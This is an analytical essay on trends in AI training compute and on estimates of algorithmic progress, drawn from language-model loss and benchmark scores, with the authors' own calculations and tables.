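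The three growth rates can differ only for a limited time, because the largest runs can't use more than 100% of the labs' capacity and the labs can't use more than 100% of the world's chips. If the largest runs grow 5× a year and the labs' capacity grows 4×, the runs' share of that capacity rises by a quarter each year. If the labs' capacity grows 4× and the world's grows 3×, the labs' share of the world's chips rises by a third each year.

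### What pays for the growth

Training costs for frontier models have risen 3.5× a year, according to Epoch AI. Multiplying that by the 1.49× yearly gain in chip performance per dollar gives 5.2× yearly growth in training compute, close to the measured 5×. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about three quarters of that growth. The hardware gains come in bursts. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

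The split into faster chips, more chips and longer runs describes the same growth in physical terms, with more chips contributing the most. It can't be combined with the split by cost, because a longer run also costs more. The three factors multiply to 3.6× a year, while a direct fit to the same group of models gives 4.2×. Epoch AI attributes the difference to missing data, since many models have figures for only some of the factors.

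Longer training runs will probably be the first of these sources of growth to run out. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier training runs has grown 1.4× a year since 2020, and argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. Developers who start later can use better chips and methods, so at some point they gain more by waiting than by training for longer.

A simple calculation shows where nine months comes from. Suppose a run must finish by a fixed date. If it lasts L years, it has to start L years before that date, with hardware and algorithms that are worse by a factor of g for each year. Its effective compute is then proportional to

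L × g^(−L)

which is largest when L = 1/ln g. Epoch AI assumes that price-performance improves 1.35× a year and algorithms 3×, so g is 4.05, and L comes to 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. That matches its median estimate. On current trends, runs reach this length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

The limit on training run length depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is disputed. At 10× a year, the Epoch AI essay's guess for software, the best length would be only 4.6 months (our calculation). So someone who believes algorithmic progress is very fast should expect longer runs to add less to future growth in training compute.

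If run lengths stop increasing and nothing else changes, growth in training compute falls from 5× a year to about 3.6×. Developers could make up the difference by training on more chips, including chips spread over several sites, but their spending would have to grow faster.

### The case for a slowdown after 2027–2029

Nesov calculates growth from the speed of training clusters. GPT-4's 24,000 A100 chips could carry out 7.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second in 2022. The 100,000-chip H100 clusters of 2024 reached 10²⁰, and the 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips planned for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, would reach about 1.1 × 10²¹ in 2026. That is roughly a 160-fold increase in four years, or 3.55× a year. This rate is lower than Epoch AI's mainly because it leaves out the growing length of training runs. Multiplying it by 1.4× to account for longer runs gives 5× a year.

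Cost is the obstacle to sustaining this growth. Nesov puts the H100 clusters at $4–5 billion each, including buildings and networking, and Abilene at $22–28 billion, an increase of about 2.35× a year. At that pace, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he calls borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks can't happen unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

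Once funding stops growing, training compute grows only through better price-performance, at about 1.4× a year. The 4.2× scenario for effective compute assumes this. Training systems would become about 2,000 times faster between 2022 and 2028, and another 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

Some readers expected a milder slowdown. One multiplied the growth rates of chip performance per unit of area, chip production and the share of chips used in the largest training runs. After an investment slowdown, that share would stop growing, but production might still rise 1.3× a year and performance per unit of area 1.2×, for a total of 1.56×. Others pointed out that training systems would get cheaper if Nvidia's profit margins shrank. Nesov replied that eliminating those margins could cut costs by at most about 60%, and only once. At 1.4× a year, that is equivalent to less than three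 years of progress.

These objections affect estimates of the growth rate after the slowdown more than estimates of when the slowdown will come. Its timing depends on how long investors will keep paying for systems whose cost more than doubles each year. There is more evidence on that now than when Nesov wrote in 2025.

### What 2026 has added

So far, construction has kept up with his projection. He projected a 2026 system equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s, and Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre in November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the capacity of 1.5 million. Epoch AI also finds that the record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3× a year.

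The known plans for 2028 fall short of Nesov's trend. Meta's Hyperion site should have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, whereas his $140 billion system would have about 15 million. The gap could turn out to be smaller, because January is early in the year, developers can link several sites, and larger projects may not be public yet. Still, no single site in Epoch AI's forecast is close to the size his trend requires.

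Capital spending shows no sign of stopping soon. The largest cloud and technology companies spent $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, within 1% of Epoch AI's February projection. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that they will spend $770 billion over the year and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Multiplying spending growth of about 70% a year (1.7×) by 1.49× for hardware gives 2.5×, which matches the measured growth in new capacity.

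Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, further growth in their spending would depend on borrowing, outside investors or faster-rising income.

The labs plan to keep expanding their compute quickly. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 total. OpenAI's internal forecast is for a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that number is 12, its power would grow about 2.5× a year, slower than the 3× of the previous two years, although better chips will add to the growth in compute. Anthropic has committed more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in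 the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Anthropic's spending on compute reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and has been growing 4× a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

Revenue is the most direct evidence on Nesov's condition of commercial success. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later, and that Anthropic's grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and then more than tripled in one quarter. This growth makes a $140 billion system in 2028 easier to finance than it looked in 2025. But a $770 billion system in 2030 would still cost about as much as the five cloud and technology companies are on course to invest in 2026.

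The faster the labs grow, the sooner they also run out of spare capacity in the world's AI compute, a limit that Nesov's calculation doesn't include. OpenAI and Anthropic together used an estimated 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, their share starts at 20%, and their compute grows 4× a year while the world's grows 3×. Their share then doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. If other frontier labs grow just as fast, the spare capacity runs out sooner.

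After that, the labs' compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining 4× annual growth would then require capital spending to more than double each year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion. It considers this feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates economic growth. Epoch expects slower growth in frontier compute, an industry dominated by a few labs, or both within the next few years.

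Even then, growth in total capacity would slow gradually, because companies keep the chips they already have. Suppose the world's stock tripled in the past year, and spending now stays flat while hardware improves 1.4× a year. Ignoring chips that wear out, the stock would grow 1.9× in the first year, 1.7× in the second and 1.6× in the third, with the rate slowly approaching 1.4× after that. Training runs could therefore grow faster than Nesov's 1.4× a year for several years, as long as developers can combine old chips with new ones.

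## Estimating algorithmic progress from language-model loss

Ord's 3× for algorithms comes from a paper by Ho and colleagues, which exists in two versions. The headline halving time is about 8 months in both, but the error bars are very different. The 95% interval in the March 2024 preprint is 5 to 14 months, while the 90% interval in the version for the NeurIPS conference later that year is about 2 to 22 months.

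If training compute grows 4× a year, the preprint's interval implies that effective compute grows between 7× and 21× a year, with a central estimate of 11×. The later interval implies growth of between 6× and 256× a year. Analysts who agree about compute growth could therefore reach almost any estimate between 6× and 12× because of statistical uncertainty in the rate of algorithmic progress alone.

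### What the estimate is based on

Hernandez and Brown had retrained old and new image classifiers to compare them. Ho and colleagues instead collected results for about 410 language models from 2012 to 2023, mostly from published papers but also from their own evaluations of 25 of the models.

The results all measure how well a model predicts text. At each point in a test text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability assigned to the actual next token. Papers usually report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

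The test texts come from WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles, and from the Penn Treebank, an older collection. Researchers have reported perplexity on them for many years, so old and new models can be compared. Ho and colleagues also needed each model's publication date, number of parameters and amount of training data. That left 231 models. They then kept at most three from any one paper, which removed about 50 more, because near-identical models would have made the estimate look more certain than it was.

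### From a scaling law to a halving time

The analysis starts from the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its dataset became, since no one can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a finite model and finite data. The exponents α and β set how quickly these terms shrink as N and D grow.

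This law has no place for better methods. Ho and colleagues add them by assuming that each year of progress has the same effect as enlarging the model and its dataset by fixed percentages. After t years, a model with N parameters and D tokens performs like an older one with

effective parameters = N × e^(nt)

effective data = D × e^(dt)

where n and d are the yearly rates of improvement. Substituting these into the scaling law gives

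L = E + A / (N × e^(nt))^α + B / (D × e^(dt))^β

Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the two improvements multiply. Each year of better methods is worth a factor of e^(n+d) in compute, and

halving time in months = 12 × ln 2 / (n + d)

In the published version's fit, a year of better methods reduces the data term of the loss by 3.7%, while doubling the data reduces it by 2.1%. A year of better methods is therefore equivalent to about 1.8 doublings of data, or 3.5× as much data. The estimated improvement in parameter efficiency is almost exactly zero, so the total gain in effective compute is also about 3.5× a year, which means the compute needed for a given loss halves every 6.6 months (own calculation). Ho and colleagues report a median halving time of 6.1 months across 100 resampled versions of the dataset.

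In the resampled datasets, a high value for one rate tends to come with a low value for the other, so the fit measures their combined effect much better than either rate alone. It therefore doesn't show that methods have improved only in their use of data. The equation also cannot separate better data from better use of the same data.

The calculation also shows why the interval is so wide. The yearly gain in data efficiency is calculated from the ratio of two small numbers, 0.038 for the effect of a year and 0.030 for the exponent β. The 90% interval for β runs from 0.020 to 0.050. If the effect of a year were held at 0.038, that range alone would put algorithmic progress between 2.1× and 6.7× a year.

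### Choosing among 90 versions of the equation

Ho and colleagues fitted 15 equation structures, each with six settings for a penalty that discourages large parameter values, for a total of 90 versions. Some structures allow progress only in the use of parameters or only in the use of data. Others let the rate of progress differ between benchmarks, or let the scaling exponents change over time.

To compare the versions, they left out one language model at a time, fitted the equation to the rest, and checked how well it predicted the missing model's loss. Their preferred version has separate constants A and B for each benchmark but a single rate of progress. It explains about 91% of the variation in the held-out results, with a mean squared error of 0.048. The equivalent equation without algorithmic progress has an error of about 0.063, so the publication date helps predict a model's loss.

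A version with a separate rate of progress for each benchmark is more accurate than the preferred structure, with an error of 0.042. The paper uses the simpler equation because it predicts nearly as well and gives one overall rate. In the preprint, the simpler equation also did better than the structures with varying exponents, but in the published results an equation that gives transformers their own exponents has an error of 0.044. The differences are small, but they mean that the data don't clearly favour one constant rate for every kind of model.

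### Why the interval widened

Between the preprint and the published paper, Ho and colleagues rechecked their data and corrected errors. They also changed how they combine equations. The preprint combined the ten most accurate equations, several of which could share the same structure. The published paper combines the best equation of each structure, which better reflects the uncertainty about which structure is right.

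Most of the difference in the headline intervals has a simpler cause. The preprint's 5 to 14 months is the interval for the preferred equation, while the published 2 to 22 months is the interval across structures. The change is smaller when both are measured in the same way, at 95% confidence:

| | Preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred equation | 8.4 months (4.5–14.3) | 6.1 months (2.4–14.8) |
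| Across structures | 7.8 months (1.5–17.6) | 7.5 months (0.9–24.6) |

The slow end of the preferred equation's range has hardly changed. A halving time of 14.8 months means algorithmic progress of 1.75× a year, which combines with 4× growth in compute to give effective-compute growth of 7.0× a year. An estimate as low as 6× requires allowing that the preferred equation may have the wrong structure. At the fast end, a halving time of 0.9 months would mean algorithmic progress of roughly 10,000× a year. The authors say there is reason to be sceptical of such fast rates and include them for transparency.

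The preferred equation's median has also changed. It is now 6.1 months, which is 3.9× a year and brings the total to nearly 16× a year. Ord's 3× is closer to the median across structures, 7.5 months, which is 3.03× a year. Ho and colleagues' online summary gives the preprint's range of 5 to 14 months, which is too narrow.

### Matching one model at a time

In the preprint, Ho and colleagues also estimated the rate without a scaling law. They took three well-known models, found later ones with about the same loss, and calculated how much less compute the later models took. The resulting halving times were 14.9 months for Megatron-LM, 5.9 for GPT-2 and 6.9 for Gopher.

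In the published version, Ho and colleagues make two such comparisons and find halving times of 11.7 months for Megatron-LM and 16.6 months for ALiBi, or 2.0× and 1.7× a year. If compute grows 4× a year, the totals are 8.1× and 6.6×. These are the closest figures in the paper to 6×, and they cover roughly 2019 to 2023, a more recent period than the full dataset.

The authors don't rely on this method because each trend line is based on a handful of models, and the result varies greatly with the starting model. They note that the direct estimates lie within their main method's interval, but that interval is too wide for this to show close agreement. Their preferred equation gives progress about twice as fast as the direct estimates do.

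### Older estimates from image recognition

Before 2024, the main evidence on algorithmic progress in machine learning came from image recognition. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated a halving time of about 9 months by fitting a statistical equation to many image classifiers. Ho and colleagues later adapted this approach for language models.

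Applying Hernandez and Brown's rate to AI in general and multiplying it by 4× annual growth in compute gives a total of only 6.7× a year. This could explain some of the lower totals, but there is no evidence that anyone who published one calculated it this way.

Epoch AI used the image-recognition results in a 2023 forecast of when AI might transform the economy. It put the historical rate of algorithmic progress at 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, with an 80% interval of 0.244 to 0.775. It then multiplied the rate by an adjustment for the move from image recognition to more general systems, which the researchers took from an internal poll. The adjustment has a median of about 0.66 in the simulation's published settings, so the researchers thought progress would probably be slower outside image recognition. The settings also use a higher starting rate, of 0.55 orders of magnitude a year. The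 central values in these settings give algorithmic progress of 2.3× a year, and a total of 9.3× if compute grows 4× a year (own calculation).

Hernandez and Brown's estimates depend heavily on the choice of task. They found that a 2017 transformer could match a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute. That is 3.9× a year over three years, more than double their rate for image recognition. It would put total effective-compute growth at 16× a year. Because the period includes the arrival of the transformer, this rate is probably a poor estimate of progress in an ordinary three-year period.

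Language modelling has also improved quickly compared with computing generally. Ho and colleagues surveyed earlier research and found that better algorithms are often worth a doubling of compute every one to two years. At that pace, effective compute would grow between 5.7× and 8× a year. Solvers for linear programming, a common type of optimisation problem, became only about 9 times faster through better algorithms between 2001 and 2020. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the amount of practice a system needs has halved every 5 to 18 months, depending on the task.

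The table lists these estimates. The totals are calculated using compute growth of 4× a year, and brackets show intervals where the sources give them.

| Estimate | Halving time in months | Algorithmic progress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, preprint (95%) | 8 (5–14) | 2.8× (1.8–5.3×) | 11× (7–21×) |
| Ho and colleagues, preferred equation (90%) | 6.1 (3.3–11.3) | 3.9× (2.1–12×) | 16× (8–50×) |
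| Ho and colleagues, across structures (90%) | 7.5 (1.7–22.5) | 3.0× (1.4–130×) | 12× (6–530×) |
| Ho and colleagues, matching Megatron-LM | 11.7 | 2.0× | 8.1× |
| Ho and colleagues, matching ALiBi | 16.6 | 1.7× | 6.6× |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, images (80%) | 9 (5–15) | 2.5× (1.8–6.0×) | 10× (7–24×) |
| Hernandez and Brown, images | 16 | 1.7× | 6.7× |

### Scale, the transformer and everything else

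Ho and colleagues also estimate that 60–95% of the improvement in language models came from larger models and datasets, and 5–40% from better algorithms.

These shares are Shapley values, a game-theory technique that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could have improved. From a 2012 recurrent network (a design that reads text one token at a time) to GPT-3, larger models account for about 50% of the improvement, more data for 26% and better use of data for 24%. Better use of data accounts for only 7% of the improvement from an early transformer of 2018 to GPT-3.

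The Shapley shares divide up the fall in perplexity between two particular models, not the growth of effective compute, so they can't be converted directly into growth rates. If algorithms did supply 10% of the growth in effective compute, and training compute grew 4× a year, algorithmic progress would be only 1.2× a year and the total 4.7×. But the algorithmic share of the fall in perplexity shrinks when developers increase compute very quickly between two models, even if methods improve at their usual pace.

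Ho and colleagues think this is the most likely reason for the smaller share in later years. When they allow the rate of algorithmic progress to change in 2018, the rate rises slightly, which is evidence against another possible explanation, that progress slowed after the transformer. Anson Ho, the paper's first author, has since said informally that the decline in the share isn't robust.

The transformer lowers the reducible part of the loss by about 5.4%. Loss falls so slowly with compute that an older design would need 9.6 times the compute to match this reduction (90% interval 4.3× to 34.5×), up from 7× in the preprint. On a logarithmic scale, the 9.6× gain is about 23% of the estimated gain from algorithms over nine years.

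The paper estimates the gain from one other innovation, the Chinchilla research's finding that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of training data. Correcting this gave a gain of 1.25× at the scale of GPT-2 and 1.6× at the scale of PaLM, a much larger Google model from 2022. The preprint had put the gain at up to 4×. Even 1.6× is only about 5% of the total gain from algorithms on a logarithmic scale. Together, the two best-known advances account for a little over a quarter. The rest comes from improvements that the method can't identify individually, a task for which the paper says experiments would be better suited.

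### Problems with the data

Training compute rose over the same years that methods improved. If every newer model is also larger, a statistical fit can't easily separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. The dataset includes both small and large recent models, which helps, but any error in dividing the gains between compute and methods would still carry into Ord's total.

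Data are relatively sparse before 2017, but the fit assumes a constant rate of progress from 2012 onwards. When the model allows a one-time change in the rate at the start of 2017, progress looks much faster after that date than before it. With other cut-off years between 2016 and 2020, the difference is small. The authors don't regard the result as strong evidence of an acceleration, though they add that their method could easily miss a moderate one.

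Most of the models are also small. About 80% of those with known training compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, and GPT-4 used about 2,000 times the upper figure. The Chinchilla law and OpenAI's earlier scaling law predict similar improvements from extra compute within that range and diverge only above it, so it is hard to distinguish them with this data. The 22,000× gain that the paper reports for 2014 to 2023 is an extrapolation, larger than any gain directly observed. The paper also warns that the value of an innovation can depend on scale, and experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) support this concern.

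The three benchmarks contain only two distinct test texts, because WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 share a test set. About 13% of the models were trained on both the training and test portions of a benchmark. When Ho and colleagues include only models trained on the training portion but not the test portion, the halving time is 5.7 months, close to the main result.

Changes in how researchers train and test models can also look like algorithmic progress. In one experiment, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data cut a model's perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. In another, splitting words into smaller pieces reduced perplexity by about 30%. The paper argues that algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by around 10% a year, more than gradual changes in testing could plausibly explain. This is reasonable for the whole period, but a single 30% change equals more than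 three years of progress at that rate, so it could badly distort a comparison over a short period.

Newer models also use more of the preceding text when they predict the next token. A rough calculation in the paper puts the yearly drop in loss from this at 10–60% of the drop from algorithmic progress. The paper's estimate doesn't control for this effect. Whether that inflates the estimate depends on how algorithmic progress is defined, because new methods helped make long inputs practical.

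The definition of training data may matter more than any of these. The main analysis uses dataset size, but some researchers train on the same text many times, in some cases 100 to 1,000. Each pass uses compute, so dataset size alone understates the compute used to train such models. When Ho and colleagues count every token a model processed, the median halving time drops from 6.1 to 3.0 months. When they give repeated text less weight, it drops to 3.4 months, but it rises to 5.8 months if they also assume a single pass wherever a paper doesn't report the number.

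Ho and colleagues argue against counting every repetition in full, since models learn less from text they have already seen. In the preprint, they called the results robust to this choice. In the published version, they describe the alternatives as overlapping but highly noisy. A doubling time of three months instead of six would raise algorithmic progress from 4× to 16× a year, so this choice alone could change the total by more than the gap between 6× and 12×.

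Other checks produce smaller changes. Adjusting for vocabulary size gives 5.5 months, allowing for unavoidable loss gives 5.4, and modelling the similarity of results from the same paper gives 4.5. All three imply faster progress than the 8-month estimate, whereas the direct comparisons with Megatron-LM and ALiBi imply slower progress. The commonly cited 3× a year therefore lies between two groups of estimates from a single paper, and neither group is precise enough to rule it out.

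### Post-training and the recent rate

The dataset ends in 2023, so it can't show whether progress in pre-training has sped up or slowed down since. It also leaves out post-training, which can make a model far better at mathematics or programming without lowering its loss on Wikipedia articles.

In 2025, Ho informally estimated that algorithms account for about half of recent progress. That is a larger share than in the paper, apparently because he now includes post-training. If he means half of the growth on a logarithmic scale, algorithms contribute the same multiple as training compute. Effective compute would then grow 16× a year if training compute grows 4×, or about 20× if it grows 4.5×.

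Greenblatt, whose 4.5× for algorithms includes gains on practical tasks, guesses that progress measured by loss alone has been somewhat slower than 3× a year over the last two or three years. On that view, updating the 3× with recent loss data would bring total effective-compute growth below 12× a year, while including post-training would raise it, perhaps to 16× or more. Neither estimate comes from a new statistical fit, and Epoch AI's later work uses benchmark scores instead of loss.

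## Estimating algorithmic progress from benchmark scores

Text-prediction loss became a poor guide to AI progress once developers began heavily improving their models after pre-training. Benchmark scores reflect much of the improvement that loss misses. Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The two used about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores far higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Epoch AI uses the rise in MMLU scores with compute among older GPT models to estimate that better methods and data had the same effect as increasing training compute 2× to 5× a year.

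Estimates for post-training alone are rough. Epoch AI lists gains of about 10× from early reasoning models on science and mathematics tests, and 5× to 30× from most individual techniques. It also lists an informal estimate of 3× a year from Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it. If pre-training and post-training each improved 3× a year and the gains multiplied, software progress would be 9× a year, close to the Epoch AI essay's guess of 10×. There isn't enough public data to check this.

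Most benchmarks become too easy for new models within a year or two, so measuring a longer trend requires combining several. The available compute figures also still cover mainly pre-training. Comparing benchmark scores with these figures therefore counts the gains from post-training but leaves out the compute used for it.

### Catch-up and the frontier

Benchmark data are best suited to measuring catch-up progress, which is the rate of decline in the training compute needed to match an already achieved capability. The calculation requires only each model's benchmark scores, release date and estimated training compute.

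Effective compute depends on how much more the newest methods get out of the largest training runs than older methods would. Nobody observes this directly, because developers don't use three-year-old methods in today's largest training runs.

Aaron Scher, who wrote MIRI's analysis of catch-up progress, gives several reasons why the two rates could differ. Once a strong model exists, other developers can catch up faster because they can train on its outputs and they know that the capability is achievable, and sometimes how to achieve it. But if extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns at the frontier, a better method there could have the same effect as multiplying compute by a very large factor. Scher says he is unsure how sharply returns diminish on practical tasks.

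Some evidence suggests that methods matter more for small models than for the best ones. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The training compute of the top models rose almost 5,000-fold. Methods shared across the industry had the effect of only about a 7.5-fold increase in compute, or 11-fold under different assumptions, and companies' own techniques also contributed far less than compute. Among small models, however, better methods raised scores slightly even as training compute fell. A catch-up rate measured on small models could therefore be much higher than the rate at the frontier.

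### Joining 38 benchmarks on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tackled the problem of short-lived benchmarks by putting 38 of them on a single scale. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models, each tested on at least four of the benchmarks, and fitted one equation to all of them:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps scores between 0% and 100%. When C equals D, the score is 50%. Two models that were never scored on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models were scored on both.

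The scale has no natural unit, so the researchers gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 then has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The equation predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93% for them (own calculation), so most of the information about the gap between them must come from harder tests. The capability of the best models has risen by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

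To estimate algorithmic progress, the researchers then assume that

C = k × ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is the benefit of adding compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k from three families of Meta's open models, with four models in each. Models in a family share the same methods and data, so differences in capability should reflect compute. The average k is 0.168, which means that ten times the compute adds 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 units of capability.

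With k fixed, they could calculate b for every model. Among the most capable models, leaving out those trained by distillation, b rose by 0.297 units a year. To gain 0.297 units from compute alone, a developer would need to multiply it by

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 5.9

which is the paper's central estimate of about 6× a year.

The result is very sensitive to k:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Algorithmic progress (95% interval) |
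|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2–10×) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1–10×) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7–50×) |

A low k raises the estimate because it attributes less of the improvement in capability to compute and more to methods, and because it makes each unit of improvement equivalent to more compute. The paper's overall range, 1× to 50×, comes from these three families. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. The other two families give 4× and 5×, not far above the 3× that Ho and other co-authors found from loss in 2024.

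The appendix of the Rosetta Stone paper contains several alternative estimates. Estimating k from all models at once gives a k of 0.22 and algorithmic progress of 2.7× a year (1.1–6.5×). The researchers expect this to be too low, because this approach attributes to compute some of the gains from better methods. A regression that includes release date gives 20× a year (7–40×) and implies a k of about 0.12 (own calculation), roughly half the value without the date. Estimates from the same data can differ sevenfold, depending on how the analyst separates the effect of compute from that of time.

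Selecting the models with the best methods at each date, rather than the most capable models, gives 9× a year (3–40×). Directly counting how much compute later models needed to match earlier ones gives a median of 10×, but the results for individual capability levels range from 2× to 400×. The researchers consider this last method quite unreliable, though it is essentially the one Scher prefers.

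### Matching earlier scores with less compute

Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. At the time, the index averaged ten benchmarks. For each of several scores, he listed the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had, and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute against release date. The slope gives the rate of catch-up progress at that score.

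| Index score to reach | Models on the line | Period | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023 to August 2025 | 16× |
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 70× |
| 15 | 6 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 11× |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 9× |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17× |
| 35 | 5 | January to September 2025 | 26× |
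| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 17× |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2× |
| 55 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 11× |
| 60 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 6× |

The median slope is 16× a year. Scher's other headline figure, roughly 60×, is a weighted average of the slopes on a logarithmic scale, with weights he chose by judgement. He gave no weight to scores of 50 and above, where each line has only two models. An unweighted average of all twelve slopes gives 30×.

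Removing the row for a score of 45 lowers the weighted average from 57× to 25× (own calculation) but hardly changes the median. That row's 30,000× a year is extrapolated from a line covering only seven months, during which the fitted compute requirement fell about 300-fold. The median is the better summary, though the rows aren't independent, since a single efficient model can appear in several of them.

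Scher also compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months later, took 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP and outperformed it when allowed to reason before answering. That is an 11-fold reduction in training compute, or about 47× a year (own calculation). But the newer model saved training compute partly by using more compute for each answer. It produced around seven times as many tokens on the index and, at Scher's preferred prices, cost about 11 times as much to run.

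Scher's own forecast, which also takes earlier research into account, is 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 after an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. To make his forecast testable, Scher predicted that a year later some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. He expected the index to change its mix of benchmarks over time, which makes the prediction harder to check.

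### Objections to the high estimates

A reader of Scher's analysis argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B had inflated the results because they used compute inefficiently. If a developer reaches a score by using a lot of compute with mediocre methods, the next developer will match it with much less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week after Grok 3 and reached the same band of scores, but is estimated to have taken much less compute, a difference that a week of research can't explain. When Scher repeated the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The reader accepted that the two models weren't the main cause.

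Errors in the compute estimates are harder to deal with, because the method tends to put models with underestimated compute on the line and drop those with overestimated compute. An early version of the analysis gave about 200× a year because Epoch AI's database had the wrong compute for a couple of models. Scher corrected the clear errors, but ordinary noise has the same effect on a smaller scale.

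Missing models can also distort the slopes of the lines. GPT-4, which scored 21.5, is the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20, so the lowest four rows all start with it. GPT-3.5 Turbo passed 5 earlier, but it is missing because it has no compute estimate. When a line starts with a model that scores far above the threshold, its starting compute is too high and the later fall in compute looks too steep.

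Developers may also train models towards the benchmarks, and test questions can leak into training data. Both problems probably grow over time, so they make recent models look more efficient than they are. Scher acknowledged both as important limitations. Epoch AI thinks training towards benchmarks justifies only slightly more scepticism about fast progress, because some of the gains carry over to other tasks.

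In the Rosetta Stone paper, Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing benchmarks AI companies report in their announcements with benchmarks they don't. Models looked 0.12 units more capable on the reported ones, a difference that wasn't statistically significant but could still matter. If it had built up over two years, removing it would cut the yearly rise in b from 0.297 to 0.237, and algorithmic progress from 6× to about 4× (own calculation). The test also can't detect training that improves scores on both groups of benchmarks more than it improves practical work.

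Scher disagrees with leaving out distilled models. He argues that existing models will normally help to train new ones, so an estimate of how quickly others catch up should include that help. This is reasonable for estimating how soon a dangerous capability will become cheap, but less suitable for effective compute, because distillation doesn't advance the frontier. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the original's capability with 3% of its training compute, which looks like a 33-fold gain if only the small model's compute counts. Even so, including distilled models in the Rosetta Stone analysis left the estimate at about 5×. That is only weak reassurance, since companies often don't disclose which models they distilled.

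The longer answers of reasoning models raise a similar problem. Scher counts them as algorithmic progress, just as earlier analysts counted the transformer. He also thinks inference is usually cheap enough to ignore when assessing whether a model can do something dangerous at all, and cites a study in which each successful cyberattack cost about $24. The reader replied that the cost of running the model matters for the most valuable tasks AI can now do. The reader's argument is stronger for effective compute, because the formula excludes inference compute.

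*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against very fast catch-up on some tests. It uses about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest scores that models typically reach at each level of pre-training compute on six benchmarks. On four of them, limits fitted to older models also described newer ones, with an error below 2%. In mathematical reasoning, the limit kept rising. If the compute needed for a given score had fallen 16× a year on all six, many newer models should have exceeded the old limits. The fitted curves level off at high scores, so a benchmark that models had nearly mastered would look stable even if methods were improving quickly. But the contrast with mathematics suggests that the choice of benchmarks accounts for some of the disagreement between estimates.

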